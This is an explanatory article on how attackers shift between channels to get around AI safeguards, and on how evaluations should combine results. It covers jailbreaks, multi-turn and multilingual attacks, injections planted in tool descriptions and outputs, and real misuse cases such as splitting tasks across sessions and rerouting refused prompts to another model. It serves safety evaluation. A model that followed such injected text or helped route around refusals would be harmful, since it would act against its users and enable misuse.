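# Attack displacement across AI safeguards: how attackers change channels and how evaluations should combine the results

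## Attack channels and why attackers change them

Companies that develop AI models such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini try to stop people from using the models for serious harm, for example to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also try to stop outsiders from taking control of a model while it works for somebody else. A *safeguard* is any measure with either purpose. Attackers look for ways around safeguards, and developers close the gaps they learn about.

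A *channel* is a route by which an attacker can reach or influence a model, such as a typed question or a web page that the model reads. *Hardening* a channel means changing a safeguard so that attacks through it succeed less often or require more resources. Attackers may respond by switching to another channel, model or goal, which is called *displacement*. The term comes from criminology, where it describes burglars who leave a newly patrolled street for the next one. Hardening can also discourage attackers enough to reduce attacks on channels that were not hardened, an effect called *spillover protection*, or diffusion of benefits in criminology. An evaluator who retests only the hardened channel will miss both effects, and may report an improvement when the total harm has not changed.

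### Safeguards and two kinds of attack

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that hosts the model can add filters, which are separate programs that check each incoming request and outgoing answer. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of leading models by the research group FAR.AI, also recommends monitors that watch a model's intermediate reasoning and internal activity. In account monitoring, investigators look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban the people behind them.

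A copy of a model keeps its refusal training but not the host's filters and account monitoring. This matters most for an *open-weight model*, whose parameters ("weights") anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. An attacker who runs such a model on their own hardware faces only its refusal training, and can try to remove it with further training.

A *jailbreak* is an input that a user, acting as the attacker, gives a model to get help its safeguards are meant to block. A *universal jailbreak* can be reused and works on most harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold, and Timm and colleagues set theirs at 75% of the test requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

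In a *prompt injection*, the attacker is usually a third party who places hostile instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. The system revealed the credentials it held, including keys to several providers' models. The attacker then tried similar techniques on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days.

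Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected that people often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. By his definitions, prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to its developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into the model. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions. The loose usage persists in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which describes attackers who told the Gemini model that it was a security expert and calls this jailbreak "a simple form of prompt injection".

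Keeping the terms apart is useful to evaluators in practice. Training a model to recognise dangerous chemistry does little to stop it from following an injected instruction to forward an email, because forwarding an email is a legitimate request when an authorised person makes it.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual score for either kind of attack is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts, or of attacker goals, that succeed under a stated test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken the ASR to a survival rate in a medical trial. A trial that compared three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one would be misleading, however many patients it enrolled. Comparing two ASRs can be misleading in the same way if the tests used different harmful requests, gave the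 attacker different resources or information, or defined success differently.

The measured success rate also depends on how testers count attempts. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on any one try. A tester who makes one try per goal will report about 5%. A tester who allows 20 independent tries, and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works, will report about 64% for the same model, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

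The ASR also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against 600 human-labelled answers. It missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers. An ASR is therefore an estimate, and its error may differ between models and channels.

Results from several channels can be summarized in two natural ways. If testers try 100 attacker goals and achieve 30 through long conversations and 20 through tool outputs, including 10 achieved through both, the *worst-channel rate* is 30%, the highest ASR among the channels tested. The *any-channel rate* is 40%, the share of goals achieved through at least one channel. Neither rate measures the success of an *adaptive attacker*, who changes method after seeing how the safeguards respond, unless the testers also adapted in this way.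 Timm and colleagues instead sent prepared messages and left methods that search against the live model for later work.

### Listing the channels

A list of channels starts from one attacker goal, because the goal determines which channels are available. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask any capable model, including one running on a home computer. But someone who wants a company's assistant to leak confidential mail has to reach that assistant, and breaking another developer's model doesn't help unless the assistant depends on it.

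After fixing the attacker's goal, the evaluator asks what access the attacker has. This may be an ordinary account, a programming interface, control of a web page that the model will read, or a computer that can run a model. The evaluator then lists every route this access opens, including routes that nobody plans to test. Security engineers often draw the result as an attack tree, with the goal at the top and the routes branching below it.

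| Channel | What the attacker does | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Sends one message containing the request, often inside a story or a false role | User account |
| Conversation | Works towards the request over several turns | User account |
| Encoded text | Writes the request in a code that the model can read | User account |
| Images | Puts the request into a picture | Account on a model that accepts images |
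| Other languages | Asks in a language that the safeguards may cover less well | User account |
| System prompt and message history | Writes the model's standing instructions, or invents earlier turns in which it complied | Usually a programming interface |
| Tool outputs | Plants instructions in a page, email or search result that the model will fetch | Control of that material |
| Tool descriptions | Plants instructions in the text that explains a tool to the model | Control of a tool the victim connects |
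| Memory and files | Plants instructions in saved notes or documents that the model will load later | A way to write to them |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples that weaken its refusals | A fine-tuning service |
| Downloaded weights | Runs an open-weight model privately and alters it at will | A suitable computer |
| Work split across sessions | Breaks a project into harmless-looking pieces | One or more accounts |
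| Other developers' models | Takes the same request to a model with weaker safeguards | Account elsewhere |

People who use AI models only through a chat window don't see some of these routes. A customer using a programming interface can write the system prompt, which models treat as more authoritative than a user's message, and can submit a made-up conversation history. Timm and colleagues add that models sometimes give tool definitions and tool results more authority than the user's words.

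Splitting work across sessions is easy to overlook because each request may pass inspection on its own. Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of its requests. The cell hid the software's purpose and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed all of it.

One attack can use several rows of the table at once, such as an encoded request that follows an invented history. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques and counted more than 100 million valid combinations. That is too many to test, but the channels into the model are few enough to list on one page, which is a good reason to organise an evaluation by channel and sample attacks within each one.

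### When two routes count as one channel

As a working test, two routes count as one channel if the same fix closes both. Without such a limit, an evaluator could split the table's rows almost without end, into every cipher and every language. Two simple ciphers usually count as one channel, because a filter that decodes text before checking it can handle either. If the filter also extracts writing from pictures, a photograph of a typed request belongs to that channel too, but a request that depends on what the picture shows belongs to a different one.

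Whether two attack channels can be treated as one depends on the defence. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical hostile text either in a tool's output or in its description. Two prompt defences, repeating the user's instruction and marking untrusted text, greatly reduced attacks through tool outputs, but attacks through descriptions still succeeded much more often. A filter that took the descriptions into account suppressed attacks through both. A developer who relies on the prompt defences therefore has two channels to defend, while one who installs the filter can treat them as one as long as tests show that it suppresses attacks through both.

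Account bans work similarly. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used two large pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly shifted their traffic to the second. The pools were separate routes because banning one left the other open, but they would have been a single route against identity checks strong enough to stop both.

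The fix must also be one the developer would adopt. Otherwise, switching the model off would count as a fix, and since that closes every route, any list would shrink to a single row.

It helps to know which safeguard stopped an attack. *ChannelGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence for systems in which several models cooperate, reports one experiment run without that defence. Neither GPT-5 nor Llama leaked any protected information. With GPT-5, however, the filter on Microsoft's Azure hosting service blocked 54 of the 90 attacks, while Llama handled all 90 itself. The two models had equal scores but different risks, and a customer who moved GPT-5 to a host without that filter would need to test it again.

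### Why the cheapest channel sets the price

The *cost to break* a channel is the estimated money or effort an attacker needs to find a working attack. Suppose that an attacker can reach the same goal through channel A for $50 or through channel B for $60. The attacker's cheapest price is the smaller of the two, $50. The developer now hardens A until an attack on it costs $5,000:

- before the fix, the cheapest price is min($50, $60) = $50;
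- after the fix, the cheapest price is min($5,000, $60) = $60.

Suppose a safeguard raises the cost of an attack through channel A from $50 to $5,000, while channel B still costs $60. A test of A alone would show that attacks had become a hundred times as expensive, but the attacker can switch to B and pay only $10 more than before. Strengthening A further would not raise the attacker's cost, because B would still be cheaper. Raising the cost of B to $5,000 as well would bring the minimum cost to $5,000, and so would a single fix that raised both channels to that level from the start.

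This calculation assumes that the attacker knows about B, has access to it and gets the same result from it. An evaluator should check these assumptions. If B is a fine-tuning service open only to approved businesses, an attacker with a free account faces the full increase to $5,000. Some attackers will not look for another route. The $60 is the least that a well-informed attacker with access to both channels would have to pay, not a prediction of how many attackers will pay it.

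Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of breaking leading models from different developers varied more than a hundredfold in July 2026, and warn that people stopped by one model could "shop around" for another. The estimates show that attackers could find an easier target by switching models, but the study did not follow any attackers to see whether they switched.

### Moving to another channel, model or goal

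The destination of a move affects both the harm that follows and who is able to observe it.

An attacker who changes *channel* keeps the same model and the same aim. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build surveillance software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a similar pattern among Russian-speaking criminals. ChatGPT refused their direct requests for malicious content, so they typically asked for components instead. The developer can detect these changes in its own records if it connects the sessions.

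When an attacker switches to a competitor's *model*, the first developer can't tell from its own records whether they switched or gave up. The new model may be less capable, in which case the safeguard has still helped even though the attacker carries on.

Attackers can also settle for a different *goal*. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. When Claude refused, Anthropic reports, the propagandist attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operation continued, but without Claude's help in naming targets. An evaluation that records only whether an attacker stayed active would miss this effect of the refusal.

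### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of displacement often run together three claims: that channels differ in weakness, that attackers move between them, and that hardening caused the move.

A laboratory can establish that *some channels are weaker than others* by testing each with the same goals, judge and attacker resources. Sakib and colleagues came close to this by changing only where the hostile text appeared. Against Gemini-3-Flash, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through tool descriptions. The order reversed for GPT-4.1, with 54.9% through tool outputs and 6.8% through tool descriptions.

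Figures from separate tests are much weaker evidence. *False Floors* (2026) compares 0 successes in 140 browser-based attacks on two leading models with a 50.5% success rate for attacks through skill files, which contain instructions that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. The paper notes that the attacks and test designs differed, so an unknown part of the gap may come from the tests. Comparisons that include fine-tuning or downloaded weights are harder still, and Chouldechova and colleagues leave them out of their framework because they require a different set-up.

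Showing that attackers move between channels requires records of the same attacker using one channel and later another. Laboratory scores cannot show this, nor can evidence that an attacker used two channels at once. For example, Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a Russia-based group used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for a separate video model. The group seems to have used each model for the task it suited, rather than switching between them.

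A real move can also have nothing to do with safeguards. One researcher in Anthropic's report, who was planning risky experiments on bird flu, switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired the older model. Anthropic argues that its safeguards had already confined this person to weaker models. That is plausible, but the natural evidence for it would be an earlier attempt to use a stronger model, and Anthropic doesn't mention one.

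To show that hardening one channel caused attackers to move to another, an investigator has to estimate what they would have done without the fix. The best evidence would be counts of attacks on several channels before and after the change, compared with counts for a similar group of users or models that did not receive it. Economists had roughly this kind of data when airports introduced metal detectors. A developer could collect it by giving some accounts a safeguard earlier than others, but would still need competitors' help to track attackers who moved to their systems.

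Without such a comparison, the next best evidence is an attacker's own stated reason for switching. Anthropic found evidence of this kind in May 2026, after blocking a request involving a grant application for work that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later wrote a software test that failed if a forbidden biology prompt reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. The code leaves little doubt that refusals caused the rerouting. However, it only shows the effect of an existing safeguard and cannot be used to estimate how much more traffic would move if Anthropic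 made that safeguard stricter.

Most cases are less clear. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other messages mentioned the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, running on local machines. The campaign's planners may have used one of these models instead, but OpenAI could not confirm that they had used either. The user also described some 300 human operators in one province, who could have written the plan themselves.

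Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are notable and novel, not typical. An attacker who gives up after a refusal makes a poor case study, so published cases will contain more displacement than spillover protection, regardless of which is more common in practice.

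## Testing single prompts against conversations, disguised wording and other languages

Anyone who can send a model one message can usually also send five, write in Spanish or attach a picture. Switching between these channels takes an attacker almost no effort. The studies below measure how much a model's resistance varies across channels, though none of them tracked real attackers.

### How a conversation can hide its purpose

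A safeguard that checks each message separately can pass every message in a conversation whose overall purpose is harmful. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, describes a typical attack in which the early messages establish an innocent context and the attacker reveals the harmful aim only after the model has accepted part of it. The model reads the whole conversation, but a filter built for single prompts receives only the latest message, which may look harmless.

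Giving the filter the whole conversation helps only partly. *SoK* (2026), a classification of multi-turn jailbreaks, lists four ways to organise a harmful intent: through the wording of the messages, the strategy that connects them, parallel branches of a conversation, or separate sessions. A filter that reads one full conversation may catch the first two, but a developer has to link branches and sessions to catch the others. Catching the criminals who split refused projects into smaller tasks also requires this linking.

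The length of the test matters too. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), a set of test dialogues, safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then dropped sharply, so a tester who stopped after two turns would have missed this drop.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found signs that three small open-weight models register harm more clearly as an attack goes on. A simple linear test on the models' internal activity generally got better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones as the attack progressed, and did worse when the researchers removed the earlier turns. But this signal of harm was only weakly related to the activity that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal. The models seem to have carried information about the harm without acting on it. This could explain why safeguards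 trained on single prompts weaken in conversation, though the experiments did not test causes and larger models may behave differently.

A conversation also gives the attacker more tries, and each refusal is a clue about what to change. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, found that, on average, about half of the messages in a successful attack are enough to repeat its result, which suggests that the others mainly helped the attacker find an approach that worked. This complicates any comparison between conversations and single prompts, because a tester could also give a single-prompt attacker extra tries.

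### Cisco's test of fifteen models

In *Proprietary Problems*, a May 2026 report from the networking and security company Cisco, Conley and Chang compared single prompts with conversations on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. In the conversation test, an attacker could adapt from turn to turn, and Cisco recorded 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attack success rate ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for conversations.

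The table lists the eight models whose two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-prompt rate.

| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
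| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than Amazon's Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but Nova 2 Lite did better on conversations, so a company's choice between them would depend on which test it used. A difference in difficulty can't explain this, since a harder test should make both models do worse. The models have different weaknesses, at least on the material Cisco used.

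Attack success depended more on the model than on the attacker's conversational strategy. The average success rate across the 15 models ranged from 20.04% for the least effective of five strategies to 29.89% for the most effective. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points.

Weaknesses to single prompts, by contrast, clustered in a few techniques, the most effective of which succeeded 37.50% of the time. Conley and Chang recommend fixing these first, because a few fixes could noticeably lower the overall success rate of single-prompt attacks on a model. That is sensible, but the fixes might not make attacks through conversations any less successful, so the developer would need to rerun both tests before claiming that the model is safer.

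### What the negative gaps mean

An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as with single prompts, according to Cisco's blog post on the new report. On the published figures, the three Nova models break that pattern, so conversation is not always the weaker channel. Someone who tested only conversations would have ranked Nova 2 Lite as the safest of the 15 models, even though a third of the single prompts worked on it.

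Yet a conversation should never be harder than a single prompt for an attacker who is free to choose, because the attacker can open with the best single prompt available and stop there. If attacks on the Nova models did worse in conversation, then the conversation test used weaker attacks or harder goals than the single-prompt test, or counted successes differently.

Counting successes by conversation instead of by attack might alone close Nova 2 Lite's gap of −26 points. Cisco's conversation rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, which was 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite, and an average conversation contained about 4.8 attacks. If Nova 2 Lite's conversations were of average length and each success fell in a different one, about 38% of the conversations (4.8 × 7.89%) would have contained a success, slightly more than its single-prompt rate of 34.05%. If the successes all came from the same few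 conversations, the share would be close to 8%.

A tester who finds a negative gap should first reuse the successful single prompts as opening messages in the conversation test. If the gap disappears, it came from the choice of attacks.

### Whether Cisco's two tests matched

Cisco's report doesn't show that its single-prompt and conversation tests had the same goals. It sorts the single prompts into categories such as hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, and the conversations into categories such as murder, bomb threats and prompt extraction. The effort also differed, because each single prompt was one fixed attempt, while the attacker in a conversation could respond to the model's answers. Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without judging the answers again.

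GPT-5.4's 22-point rise may therefore combine the effects of conversation, a different mix of goals and additional tries, and the report gives no way to separate them. Its figures are better evidence of how models compare on one test than of how much one model weakens between the two tests.

Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a product, AI Defense, and its blog post argues that companies need protection outside the model because no model resists repeated attack. The study tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add, and Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates. Conley and Chang disclose both choices, which are legitimate in a stress test, but these choices make the models look more in need of outside protection than they might be in use.

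Studies that match the tests more closely find smaller differences between single prompts and conversations. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) put the same attacks into both formats and found average success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations. Models differed more than these averages suggest. With Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, and some worked only as single prompts. These models are long out of date, but the results show that splitting an attack over several turns can weaken it even when the goal stays the same.

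*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to talk another into misusing its tools. An attacker limited to one message, but allowed more text, reached a peak success rate of 73.1% on the hardest tasks, compared with 77.4% for an attacker allowed up to three turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single prompts with the same harmful aims. However, a separate attack generator wrote the single prompts, so the comparison varied the attack method as well as the number of turns.

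### Languages and images

An attacker can also keep the goal and change the form of the prompt. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 363 attack scenarios, each in four forms: English text, English text with an image, and human translations of both into Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 52,272 ratings, and any rating above 1 counted as a success for the attacker.

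| Model | English text | English with image | Spanish text | Spanish with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. In Spanish, GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on text and worse with images, but by less than two points in each case. No single correction factor could turn the English results into the Spanish ones, because the order of the models changes.

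Averages can conceal differences between channels in individual models. Across all models and both languages, text-only attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time and attacks combining text with an image succeeded 24.4% of the time. For Pixtral Large in English, the rates were 55.4% and 45.5%. If its developer, Mistral, cut the success rate of English text-only attacks to 20% and changed nothing else, the worst-channel rate would fall only to 45.5%, because attackers could still add an image.

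The comparison between languages is less reliable than the one between text and images, because different people rated the English and Spanish answers, while the same people rated answers to both text and images within each language. Ford and colleagues point out that more lenient Spanish raters would have lowered every model's rate, whereas Qwen Omni's rose. That rules out a uniform difference in strictness, but the two groups could still have reacted differently to particular models' styles.

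Nearly all the verbal tricks worked less well in Spanish than in English. Role-play weakened most, with its odds of success falling by about half, while openly harmful images became more effective. Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers training safeguards mostly on English. That explanation doesn't fit well, because if models had learned to recognise verbal tricks mainly in English, the tricks should work better in Spanish. Translation may have made some of the prompts less persuasive, a possibility the researchers do not fully exclude.

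The lead researchers work for Appen, a company that sells human-rated data and would gain business from their advice to test with native speakers. The advice is still reasonable for any model with users in several languages. Spanish is a mild test because models are trained on a great deal of it. Ford and colleagues cite earlier work in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data made attacks succeed much more often.

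### Disguised wording and partial answers

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, tested which part of a safeguard fails when an attacker disguises the wording. They divide safeguards into four checkpoints, two that examine the request and two that examine the answer. In each pair, one checkpoint looks for suspicious words and the other for a harmful purpose. They altered 81 harmful requests with 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint, and ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

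Each cell below gives two scores. The first is the binary ASR, the share of tests in which the model complied fully. The second is a severity-weighted score, which gives 0 for a refusal, one third for a small leak, two thirds for most of the requested information and 1 for full compliance.

| Checkpoint targeted | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 2% / 7% | 2% / 7% | 11% / 21% |
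| Words in the request | 3% / 10% | 3% / 8% | 12% / 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 7% / 62% | 3% / 45% | 33% / 72% |
| Words in the answer | 61% / 87% | 24% / 51% | 34% / 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 47% / 82% | 39% / 80% | 33% / 78% |

Checks on the words of a request did best. Attacks aimed at them had an average weighted score of 13%, compared with 72% to 79% for attacks aimed at checks on the answer. Two ways of disguising the spelling did worse than asking plainly, apparently because the models recognised the disguise and treated the request as suspicious. Based on these results, a developer choosing what to fix next would gain little from more work on disguised spelling.

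The checks on answers may be stronger than the table suggests, because the prompts aimed at them also presented the request as legitimate. Each prompt therefore attacked at least two checkpoints at once. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju also inferred the checkpoints from outside, since they could not see which safeguards the companies run. They acknowledge that safety training affects every stage together.

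Another weak point is the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which was also one of the three models under test and came out safest. It agreed with human labels on 91 of 100 sampled answers. But it received only the category of harm, not the original request, so it could not check whether an answer delivered what the attacker had wanted.

Over all tests, the binary ASR was 22.6% and the weighted score 52.7%. The difference comes almost entirely from answers that gave away most of the requested information without complying fully. The models complied fully in 22.6% of the tests, gave most of the information in 41.7%, leaked a little in about 7% and refused in the rest. The weighted score is therefore

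22.6 + (2/3 × 41.7) + (1/3 × 7.0) ≈ 52.7.

The ASR for the same answers is 22.6% if only full compliance counts as success, about 64% if giving most of the information is enough, and about 71% if any leak counts. Ford and colleagues chose a low threshold like the last one, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's 22.6%.

The threshold can also hide a difference between channels. Claude Sonnet 4's binary score was 3% for both disguised words and disguised purposes, but its weighted score was much worse for disguised purposes (45%) than for disguised words (8%). The weighted score can be ambiguous, since 50% could mean that half the attacks succeeded completely or that every attack half succeeded. Evaluators should publish the number of answers at each level so that readers can calculate either score.

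### Rules for a fair comparison

Testers should try every goal through every channel, as Ford and colleagues did. They found that the scenario affected the outcome more than the model did, so if two channels are tested with different prompts, their results may differ only because of the prompts. Using the same goals also lets testers report which goals succeeded through both channels and which through only one, which they need to know to calculate the any-channel rate.

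The judge and its threshold should also stay the same. Zhang and colleagues showed how much they matter by testing five published conversation attacks on 159 harmful requests. Foot-in-the-Door succeeded against GPT-5 71.1% of the time according to its own judge, but only 12.0% of the time when three judges all had to agree. Crescendo's success rate fell less, from 24.1% to 19.0%. Requiring agreement may miss real successes, but it holds all the attacks to the same standard. In a conversation, the judge should read everything the attacker has received, because several harmless-looking answers may add up to a harmful one.

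Evaluations should also give attackers in each channel the same budget. Zhang and colleagues first allowed each attack up to 50 exchanges with the model, then at most 10, with fewer retries. Against GPT-5, the success rate of an attack called Chain of Attack fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while Crescendo's stayed at about 24%. When the budget was smaller and all three judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded, Crescendo rose from last of the five attacks to second.

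To compare single prompts with conversations, a tester can count calls to the model. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) limits conversations to five turns and adjusts its single-prompt attacks to make roughly as many calls. A more informative design would run each goal in three ways:

- one prompt;
- five prompts in five new chats, with the attacker free to revise after each answer;
- one conversation of five turns.

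Comparing the first two would show how much extra tries help, and comparing the last two would show how much the shared context adds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, recommends that testers also report whether they reset the conversation between trials, whether the attacker could see hidden signals from the safeguards, and whether success required one harmful answer or a completed task.

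The model's settings must match too, including the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Chouldechova and colleagues varied it on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate of a single try barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual prompts changed a great deal. Those individual chances affect how much repeated tries help. If the average is 10% because one prompt in ten always works and the rest never do, 20 tries per prompt still succeed on only 10% of prompts. If every prompt works one time in ten, 20 independent tries per prompt succeed at least once on about 88% of prompts.

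A single model setting can distort the comparison between single-prompt and conversation attacks. In Cisco's study, turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of conversation attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. This drop of almost 45 points exceeds the gap between the two channels for 13 of the 15 models. The success rate of single-prompt attacks fell much less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. A tester who ran the single prompts with reasoning on and the conversations with it off would report a gap of 64 points, while the reverse would give 9. Holding the setting constant gives 54 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on. Both figures belong in the evaluation, because an attacker who can choose the setting will prefer whichever leaves the model easier to attack.

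## Testing the text an agent reads from its tools

An AI agent is a model that can act through software tools, for example by searching a mailbox, making a payment or running code. It reads the text that comes with each tool as well as the user's messages, and if it obeys a prompt injection hidden in the tool's text, it acts with the user's permissions. How often such an attack succeeds can depend heavily on where the attacker puts the injection.

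### How tool text reaches the model

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their latest email.

1. The program that runs the agent asks each connected tool for its name, a description in plain language and the inputs it accepts.
2. The program adds this information and the user's request to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it responds.
3. The model picks a tool, here one that fetches email, and writes a call to it.
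4. The program runs the tool and adds its output, the text of the email, to the context.
5. The model reads the output and either answers the user or calls another tool.

Hostile text can enter through a description at step 2 or through an output at step 4. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for tool-using agents, explains that either can work because the model processes outside text in the same context from which it produces its actions. An email that should only inform the agent can therefore also redirect it.

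An attacker may be able to reach the model through a tool's output just by emailing the victim, but reaching it through a tool's description requires control of a connected tool. *MCPTox* (2025) is a benchmark based on real servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools. It points out that the agent reads the description before any tool has run. The attacker's tool may never run, because its description can lead the model to misuse a legitimate tool instead.

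Someone who controls a tool can plant text in both its description and its output. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) describes an attack that combines the two, which testing each location alone would miss. An attacker can also plant text in the agent's saved memory, where it may take effect several turns later.

Tool descriptions are easier to inspect than tool outputs. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes that a live tool server lists every tool's name, description and inputs on request, so a tester can examine them without the source code. A tool produces output only when it is called, and the same call may return something different the next day.

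### The same text in two places

Many studies of prompt injection use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. Its four suites simulate tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel, and office work. Each test pairs a user's legitimate task with an attacker's goal. A program then checks the agent's tool calls and the final state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the attack succeeded. This avoids the errors of a judge that reads the agent's answers.

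Sakib and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare identical text in tool outputs and tool descriptions. The attacker controlled the tool that carried the text, and the user's task, the attacker's goal, the other tools and the scoring stayed the same. The researchers ran 6,830 attacks on 13 models, half through tool outputs and half through tool descriptions.

The table gives the attack success rates for eight of the models, averaged over the four suites.

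| Model | Tool outputs | Tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Across all 13 models, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool outputs and 31.5% through tool descriptions. These averages are close only because individual models had large differences in opposite directions, which partly cancel out. GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attacks through outputs, the best result of any model, so a company that tested only outputs would choose it. But Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 resisted attacks through descriptions much better than GPT-5.4 did.

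The ranking of the 13 models on tool outputs barely predicted their ranking on tool descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs (44.9%), the model that was safer on one test was less safe on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 39 pairs would reverse order.

Some of these reversals could be due to chance, because models with nearly equal scores swap places easily. *False Floors* found more reversals in simulated results, where every attack ranked the models alike apart from chance, than in its real data on several attacks. Some comparisons between models also rest on different tasks, because Sakib and colleagues ran 403 task pairs on five of the models and only 175 on the other eight.

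Neither problem explains the large differences within a single AI model, since each one faced the same task pairs in both locations. Sakib and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all the attempts. Letting the effect of location vary between AI models improved the fit by 1,036, on a scale where chance alone would give about 12.

### How much a single location hides

To estimate how much risk a test of tool outputs misses, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of the two success rates for each model in each suite and subtracted the rate for outputs. The mean difference was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was 1.4. Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points) account for about four fifths of the total. Without these two models, the mean drops to 2.1 points. Some of that is probably noise, because the difference can't be negative and random errors can only add to it.

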